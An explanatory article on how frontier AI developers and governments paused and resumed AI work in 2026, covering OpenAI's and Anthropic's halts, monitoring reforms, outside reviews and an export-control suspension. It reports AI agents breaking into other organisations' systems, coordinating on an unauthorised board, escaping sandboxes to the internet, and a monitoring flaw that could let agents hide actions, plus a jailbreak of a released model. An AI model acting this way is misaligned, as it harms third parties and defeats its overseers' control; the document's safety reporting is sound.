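# Pausing frontier AI and bringing systems back into use afterwards

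## What a pause on frontier AI stops and what it leaves running

A pause on frontier AI temporarily halts some of the work of building or using the most capable AI systems. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the few companies that build them. Supporters of a pause want time to test a model, secure the computers it runs on, write rules, or learn how to control systems that act on their own. Opponents argue that the time would benefit any rival who keeps working.

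Hardly any pause, proposed or real, covers all work on AI. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. The effect of a pause depends on which stage of a model's development or use it interrupts.

### From pretraining to the customer

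Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the job probably took four to six months. A halt at this stage prevents the developer from making its next base model, but the developer can still improve, use and sell every model it already has. Customers notice nothing until the new model would have come out. The halt may not stop all the work that feeds into pretraining. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, but UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research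 inside the company continued and would make up some of the lost time.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The developer gives the model tasks, such as fixing a program, and rewards it for succeeding. Pausing RL keeps a pretrained model from getting better at such tasks, but the developer can still pretrain another model. Which RL runs must stop depends on the pause's exact wording. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week pause applied to RL on the company's latest models "intended for deployment". OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run for longer and meanwhile did smaller runs to see how the models behaved.

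Developers also test their models, during training and after it. Testing is inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs from it, so a ban on training does not touch it. It carries risks of its own. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents were sitting a cybersecurity test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's first response was to pause inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. But a halt on testing also cuts off the evidence that anyone would need in order to judge a model safe, and OpenAI accordingly gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved Astra's paused workloads to more secure systems. (Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend.)

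Companies usually use a finished model internally before any customer sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. A ban on release does not stop this use. For example, while Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI used an internal version to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, according to the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic (Clark, in *Import AI 467*). Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and Kwon and Casper note that an internal system may have permission to change experimental code and launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that companies may test such systems less thoroughly than the ones they sell, though it acknowledges that this is speculation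 because outsiders can see so little.

The main worry about internal use is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Developers increasingly use their best models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). A company under a release ban could continue to do this. It would lose sales, and the public would know less about what the newest systems can do, but its research would still speed up.

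Existing law covers companies' internal use of AI unevenly. Kwon and Casper found that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, would give regulators no enforcement power until a developer released a system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use, but both leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that companies put into service for their own use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants any pause to include internal models. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that one simple way to enforce this is to make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training or automated research.

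Release and customer use are the last two points at which someone can step in. A halt on release can be partial. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials raised concerns. Cutting off customers who already have a model is the harshest step for them and the only one that removes a capability people outside the developer already have, but it does not slow the training of a successor.

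Most proposals for a long pause would let customers keep using existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime that would limit the computing power used for training but permit inference on existing models, on the ground that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone did create a catastrophically dangerous model, inference would need monitoring too, down to small clusters of chips. Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday described to Nautilus a ten-year pause in which factories would make only chips that can run models but are impractical for training them. Companies could keep earning money from models they have already built, which makes such plans easier to accept.

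Some progress would continue even under a strict halt on training. The AI Futures Project expects that engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models, and that companies might generate training data to use later. A cap on training compute would stop even less. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the cap. Part of this progress would accumulate as overhang, unused capacity that developers could draw on as soon as the pause ended.

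### Neighbouring terms

News reports use "pause" for several different measures. A pause stops a stated activity that is meant to resume, while a delay postpones an activity that has not begun. Anthropic's decision on pretraining was a delay, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported the new date as "at least January", which left room for a further delay. One measure often causes the other. When OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that any future release could also be delayed.

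A recall withdraws a model that people are already using. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. A recall works only if the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Clark describes a prototype computer worm built by researchers in Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere. The worm runs a downloadable model on the machines it infects, so there is no provider who could revoke access.

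Finke cites authors who hold that nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI capability, which would mean a permanent ban. The 2025 "Statement on Superintelligence", which more than 134,000 people have signed, is less absolute. It calls for a prohibition on AI far beyond human ability until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support. Because the statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date, the prohibition could become a long pause or a permanent ban.

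Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow progress enough "that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*). But in an essay of November 2026 he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). In the same essay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a 14-day wait before newly trained ones could help with research on their successors. His objection was evidently to halting all AI development, since he was willing to halt parts of it.

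It is unclear how much slowing people who favour pacing have in mind. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him with approval in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. On that reading, progress could continue at today's speed. The AI Futures Project goes further and counts a temporary pause as the first and simplest tool of pacing.

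### Five facts that define a pause

Because the terms are used loosely, it is safer to ask five questions about any pause: who imposes it, what triggers it, what it covers, how long it lasts and what ends it. The table applies them to three cases. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for the first in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. OpenAI carried out the second and gave its fullest account in *Path to Astra* (2026). The third is a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

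| | 2023 open letter (a request) | OpenAI's RL pause, 2026 (carried out) | International agreement (a proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | All AI labs, or governments if the labs do not act quickly | OpenAI, on itself | A coalition of states |
| What triggers it | The signatories' belief that labs were in an out-of-control race | The Hugging Face break-in and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | States' agreement that the path to superintelligence is too dangerous |
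| What it covers | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Frontier development and research that contributes to it |
| How long it lasts | At least six months | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | No fixed length |
| What ends it | No stated test; the labs were to write shared safety rules meanwhile | New security, monitoring and alignment requirements | Possibly a years-long record of success in alignment research, among other conditions |

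The bottom row is the hardest to fill in. A date is easy to check, but it can arrive before anyone has fixed the problems that led to the pause. A condition such as "alignment research has succeeded" is closer to the purpose of the pause, but the parties may never agree that they have met it.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statement

The 2023 letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days later, says the letter did not call for an end to AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's, but the pause it called for did not happen.

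Many people who feared AI also doubted the plan. Later in 2023 a group of them held a written debate on pausing, and the organisers could not find one participant to defend a plain six-month halt, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Most participants thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the halt might not delay them. Some preferred to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have better models to study. Others wanted it to last until a regulator was in place, or indefinitely.

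In 2023, Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* reported that the company loosened this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June, Anthropic was arguing that the world should have the option of a collective slowdown.

Employees across the industry took up that idea in late July in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Clark later put the total at about 1,337. The signatories, who included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated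 AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if the need arose but did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

The 2023 letter based its limit on the power of the model in training. This time the request came from employees of the AI companies, who were worried about AI doing the research itself. They thought that no company or country could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found that this view was spreading among the industry's leaders. OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its own training that summer. Nautilus reported that the US and Chinese governments were still refusing in November to slow AI through regulation.

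### Why resuming is a problem of its own

A developer resumes work after a pause in changed conditions, partly because its competitors will have advanced. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so a six-month halt in the United States alone could use up most of it. He also cites a frontier data centre built in about four months, so a rival with enough chips could build the site for a major training run during the pause. Anthropic wrote in its June post that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

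Models also change during most pauses, because smaller experiments continue and feed into later work. The safeguards that justify a restart change the work as well. OpenAI resumed its largest RL run on 28 August under new security rules, and it estimates that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored. Anthropic used its delay to move engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security. A safety assessment from before a pause may therefore describe a system and a training process that no longer exist.

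While AI companies pause training, chips still get cheaper and political positions harden. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that the question of when to lift one would become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. No government has yet imposed a general pause on training, so her prediction is untested. Finke observes that researchers naturally started with the restrictions themselves and have given little attention to how they would loosen or end. He adds that some people see the lack of agreement about the ending as a barrier to reaching any international deal.

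## How AI companies paused and resumed work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their work several times in 2026. No government ordered the halts described here. The companies decided what to stop, what to fix, and when they had fixed enough. Both had already published policies on holding back dangerous models, but those policies explain only some of these decisions.

### What the companies had promised

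Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks AI capabilities that could cause severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, including training and internal use.

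Neither threshold obliges OpenAI to stop. The company may keep training a Critical model as long as it judges its own safeguards to be good enough. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

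Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained the company's 2023 pledge to halt dangerous work. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with a weaker pledge. A reader's comment under the short story *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* quotes Appendix A of the new policy. According to the comment, if Anthropic has a lead, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. The quotation is second-hand, but it fits what newspapers reported in February.

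Roger Dearnaley explained the reasoning behind such a condition in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose a company believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If the company stops alone, it lowers the odds from 80% to 60%. The figures are illustrative, and the argument depends on the gap between them. Every developer has reason to think it is the careful one, and a company that overrates its own care will find the argument convincing when it should not.

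So both policies depend partly on what other companies do. They also leave the main judgement, whether the safeguards are sufficient, to the company that wants to proceed.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had already halted internal use of one model, built for long tasks, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in led to much wider restrictions. It began with a research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, that the company had started training with reinforcement learning in May or June and did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, OpenAI had given the agents neither internet access nor a way to communicate with one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 1,200 agents had nevertheless exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

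OpenAI gradually lifted its first measure, the halt on some inference in its research clusters. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it fairly quickly restored a limited and more secure way for models to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's workloads had still not resumed.

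The two-week pause in RL was part of the same effort. OpenAI put stronger barriers around any program that runs code written by a model, and separated risky work from the internet so that a single failure should not let a model out. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing access rights. It also began using its own models to test the new barriers with simulated attacks.

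OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If they detect something worrying, more powerful automated systems examine what the model did, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This has made short pauses of single runs part of ordinary operations, with a clearer trigger than any of the company-wide pauses had.

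The RL pause, for which the episode became known, covered only models meant for deployment. OpenAI never meant to deploy the model behind the break-in, so taken literally, the pause would not have stopped the kind of training run that caused the break-in. The halt on inference and the new monitoring rules were broader and did cover research models. The monitoring applies to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra.

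OpenAI first halted inference because of the break-in, not because of the Preparedness Framework. It did not determine until 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. That finding led OpenAI to impose stricter rules on Astra, including monitoring of all inference in which the model uses tools. OpenAI also conceded that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework.

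The largest planned RL run had to wait until smaller runs had tested the safeguards and produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI did not publish any measure of how much evidence would be enough. It started the run on 28 August, announced on 1 September that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. Under the framework, crossing that threshold did not require OpenAI to stop, since it had judged its safeguards sufficient.

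In a later post on automating its research, OpenAI presented the RL pause as proof that it keeps its promise to slow or stop work it cannot safeguard.

### The 11-day pause in September

The repairs did not prevent another escape. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company contained the incident, but this time it stopped more of its work: training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with internal inference.

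News reports give different dates for the incident. A syndicated story carried by NDTV dated it to 2 September. OpenAI wrote, in a post quoted by The Tribune, that the pause ended on 1 October, "11 days" after it began, which puts the start at 20 September. The earlier date is probably a typo for 20 September, because OpenAI is unlikely to have waited 18 days to respond to an escape that it considered serious enough to stop training.

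During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to work on breaking out of its research environments. Testing whether a company's systems can contain capable agents requires running such agents, so even a broad halt of this kind needs an exception for testing. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI uses and in the setup of its own services. They escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to NDTV, it also barred internet access for the training of frontier models.

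OpenAI then restarted RL and internal inference. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding their actions from its monitors. This did not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. OpenAI accepted that risk and relied on monitoring and shutdown to deal with it. The standard may well be reasonable, since no one can prove that a complex computer system has no flaws left, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and reported that it had passed.

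The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. OpenAI also said it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The company had found these cases in a review of its models' activity under way since July.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

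On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced safety concerns. It had planned to release the model, an improved version of its flagship, in October. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

The training pause ended three days later, but the release remained on hold. OpenAI could resume training and internal use once it had made its computers harder to escape from. Customers, however, run a model's agents on their own systems, which lack these new barriers. A model that oversteps its instructions therefore has to behave better before it is released to them, and securing OpenAI's data centres does not improve its behaviour. This may be why the release had no date, while the training pause lasted only 11 days.

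### Anthropic's four months with Mythos

Anthropic's longest pause of the year involved a finished model, Mythos. In October Dario Amodei wrote on X that the company had held it back from February to June. In April Anthropic had declared the model too dangerous for the public because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. An unauthorised group gained access on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer sharply critical of the company. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public.

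Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's safety campaign, repeats the estimate and credits it to Reuters. Nobody outside the company can check the estimate, but a four-month hold is long when the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart.

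The hold on Mythos began in the same month that Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. The Next Web saw a paradox in Anthropic weakening its promise, withholding its strongest model and then releasing it anyway, all within six months. These events can also be read as consistent with version 3 of the policy, which lets Anthropic delay for as long as it has a lead. By Amodei's account, Anthropic did this with Mythos. The case offers no evidence on whether it would have waited without a lead.

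### The summer halt at Anthropic

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs, and at the end of July it announced that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Some of its models had been running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is normal when testing what a model can do. An error in setting up the test environment had left real systems accessible.

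On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The pause had already lasted several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal such a step.

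Besides halting runs, the company moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and assigned researchers who normally work on pretraining to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

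These criteria were a proper test for resuming, because Anthropic tied the return to specified work rather than a date. They also gave the engineers a personal reason to finish that work. However, they measured whether a team had completed its security tasks, not whether the models had become less likely to overstep their instructions, which was the other half of the problem in July.

### Pretraining delayed and releases on hold

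Anthropic next delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, without an incident prompting it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The delay resulted from this decision and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model works, so anyone who steals them has the model.

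Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference to safety and security indefinitely, and it was now moving more than 100 others. As part of this work, Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. It said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. For alignment, it was improving its RL environments and pretraining data, and before adopting a major new training method, it now checks whether the method would make a model harder to monitor.

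Anthropic itself judges whether it has made enough progress to go ahead. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The list of repairs is specific but includes no threshold for going ahead. It is hard to judge how impressive fixing 18,000 issues is without knowing how many remain and how serious they are.

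Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and he expects the smaller-scale research to recover some of the time but "far from all" of it. It is hard to say how far the delay will set Anthropic back. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspected that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and chips for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Dearnaley replied to such doubts by pointing to the staff transfers, which would be expensive to make just for show.

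Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the hold on general releases, which Amodei announced in the same essay, is to last until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve. These are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had also limited the internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing. According to Scripps News, Amodei complained of "costly delays" to both internal and external launches.

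Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so the hold on releases either began after that date or applies only to more advanced models. Rojas found every current Claude model still on sale on 1 December.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had mentioned the pretraining delay once before, in the prospectus for its share offering, which it filed on 26 October. It told investors that it had delayed its next pretraining run by more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. It listed this among the risks of buying the shares, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches compared the wording of the prospectus with that of the essay. The shares began trading on 19 November, and the essay came out 11 days later.

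The account given to investors and the one in Amodei's essay do not contradict each other. Six weeks is more than a month, and a delay can both hurt shareholders and improve safety. The accounts differ in the reasons they give and in their timing. Investors read only about theft, while the essay also gave alignment as a main reason. Anthropic has since described work on alignment, which gives that reason some support, but it may have become more important after the decision. The company must have decided before 26 October, so "recently" in Amodei's essay refers to a decision made at least five weeks earlier.

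Tech Trenches sees this as marketing, with one fact used first as a warning and then as an advertisement. But the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real. A company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus, so the blog accepts that Anthropic did move something. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but funds that track a major index had to buy the shares that same day, so the rise does not show that investors thought the delay would cost the company little.

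### The pauses compared

The table leaves out OpenAI's earlier halt to internal use of a single model.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Repairs | Test for resuming | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Hugging Face break-in; later, signs that Astra might be Critical | Some inference in research clusters; two weeks of RL on models meant for deployment | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | New security rules, applied workload by workload | METR and Redwood Research examined the monitoring as it stood on 21 July |
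| OpenAI's largest RL run, to 28 August | The same | One planned run | Smaller runs to study behaviour | The same, plus more alignment training | More evidence of alignment, amount not stated | None known |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal inference of the most capable models | Attempts by agents to break out, as a test | Software fixes, no internet access, better shutdown systems | No easy escape route that the monitors would miss | None known for the repairs as a whole |
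| GPT-6.1 Astra, from 28 September | Concerns of OpenAI's researchers | Public release | Training, from 1 October | Not stated | A balance between capability and unauthorised behaviour | None known |
| Anthropic's Mythos, February to June | The model's hacking ability | General release | Work on other models | Not stated | Anthropic's judgement | None known |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during evaluations | External cybersecurity evaluations, higher-risk RL, new product features | Other training | About 150 engineers moved to security and related work | Security criteria for each reassigned team | None known |
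| Anthropic's pretraining, November to January or later | None; a higher internal standard | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research, sales | Restricted clusters, 18,000 fixes, more than 100 staff moved | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | None known |
| Anthropic's general releases, autumn | Weak misuse classifiers | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Work on the classifiers | Better classifiers, measure not stated | None known |

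The only completed hold on a release, Anthropic's hold on Mythos, lasted about four months, much longer than the completed training pauses, which took between 11 days and several weeks. One reason is probably that a company can keep learning from an unreleased model and use it internally, whereas a halt in training delays all later work. Security repairs are also quicker than changes in a model's behaviour, since a company can patch a server in a day but has no similar fix for a model that ignores the limits of its task.

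Incidents set off most of the halts in training and testing. The exception was the pretraining delay, the only halt that a company scheduled in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic had both written policies that named dangerous capabilities ahead of time, so that they wouldn't act only after something had gone wrong, but their models broke into other people's computers before the companies acted.

OpenAI disclosed its two-week RL pause after it had ended, and Anthropic reported its summer halt several weeks after it began. Companies had often already decided how long to pause before outsiders could ask whether that was long enough.

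### Whether outsiders can verify a pause

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The company is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and it alone decides when its security work is done. The same objection applies to OpenAI's pauses.

In August 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes their statement that they took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. Their investigation covered what the agents had done, not whether OpenAI had really stopped any training.

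On 22 October, METR and Redwood published a second piece of work that bears more directly on the objection. Each had sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Someone from the company accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

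They found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Because they were outsiders with real access, they could also estimate how much the system covered. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reported that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The rest went unmonitored. OpenAI had admitted in August that its earlier monitoring did not reach every run in which a model used tools, but it had not said how large the gap was.

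The review is therefore evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that outsiders can learn nothing about a company's internal safeguards. It is much weaker evidence that anyone has verified a pause. The researchers assessed the monitoring as it existed on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they were there. They left almost six weeks before the September pause began. OpenAI later told them that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but both organisations said they had not checked this.

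The public also saw less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not disclose on their own what it had removed, although they could in some earlier evaluations. Readers of the summary therefore have to trust that the missing parts would not change its conclusions. The reviewers said they expected more openness next time.

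METR also had access to Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, so they were probably present when the company decided to delay pretraining. They were measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not examining that decision. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who are supposed to have the same access as an employee. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully provided this access, because both have intellectual property to protect.

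Outsiders can see some evidence of a pause without relying on a reviewer. In September OpenAI's agents found a flaw in a widely used data compression tool. The tool's maintainers have since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. This is independent evidence that OpenAI was testing its defences seriously, though it does not prove that training had stopped. The 100 or more organisations that OpenAI contacted could also contradict the company if its account of their cases were false. Jacob Young, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, trusted employees, some of whom would presumably speak out if Anthropic announced a pause and carried on.

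None of this shows whether a given run stopped on a given day, though that would not be hard to establish with the right records. A large training run occupies many thousands of chips, and the developer's systems log which job each chip is doing. An evaluator with access to those logs could see whether the chips had gone idle or had moved to another model, the possibility that worried Archimedes. No reviewer has yet reported checking the logs at either company.

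Even complete logs, which could show that Anthropic did not begin pretraining in November, could not show that it would have been ready to begin. To check that, an outsider would need the company's plans from before the decision. The October prospectus is the closest thing to such a record that Anthropic has published.

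## How governments suspended released models and allowed them back

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the halts described so far, but in June 2026 the US government imposed one on models that customers were already using. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department restricted who could access them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, described this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model in wide public use. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

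### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with safety classifiers that block requests on subjects such as hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its strongest models to find and fix weaknesses in software. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

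Two people close to Anthropic said that the government knew about the release in advance. One said that the company had warned officials of the date several times and that they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The other told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

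On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report showing that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had got past its safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that night and the next morning. Nolan could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative, though a source told Politico that the government had asked for the company's feedback.

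The two sides disagree about what happened on the Friday. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to the company denied this, telling Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In both accounts, officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal and Anthropic left Fable 5 on sale. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

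### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. US export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered both a German customer in Berlin and a German engineer at Anthropic's offices in California. Americans in the United States could still legally use both models.

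Anthropic could not separate the two groups because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address or an internet connection may show which country users are in, but not their citizenship. Business customers made the problem harder. The National Law Review pointed out that a company's internal tools might automatically send requests to Fable 5 on behalf of foreign staff who never logged in to it. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties for any breach, so it disabled the two models for all customers and left its other models running.

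Reddie (2026) suggested in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown made the order more visible, because American customers lost a product the government had not forbidden them to use. But the practical reason is enough to explain the decision.

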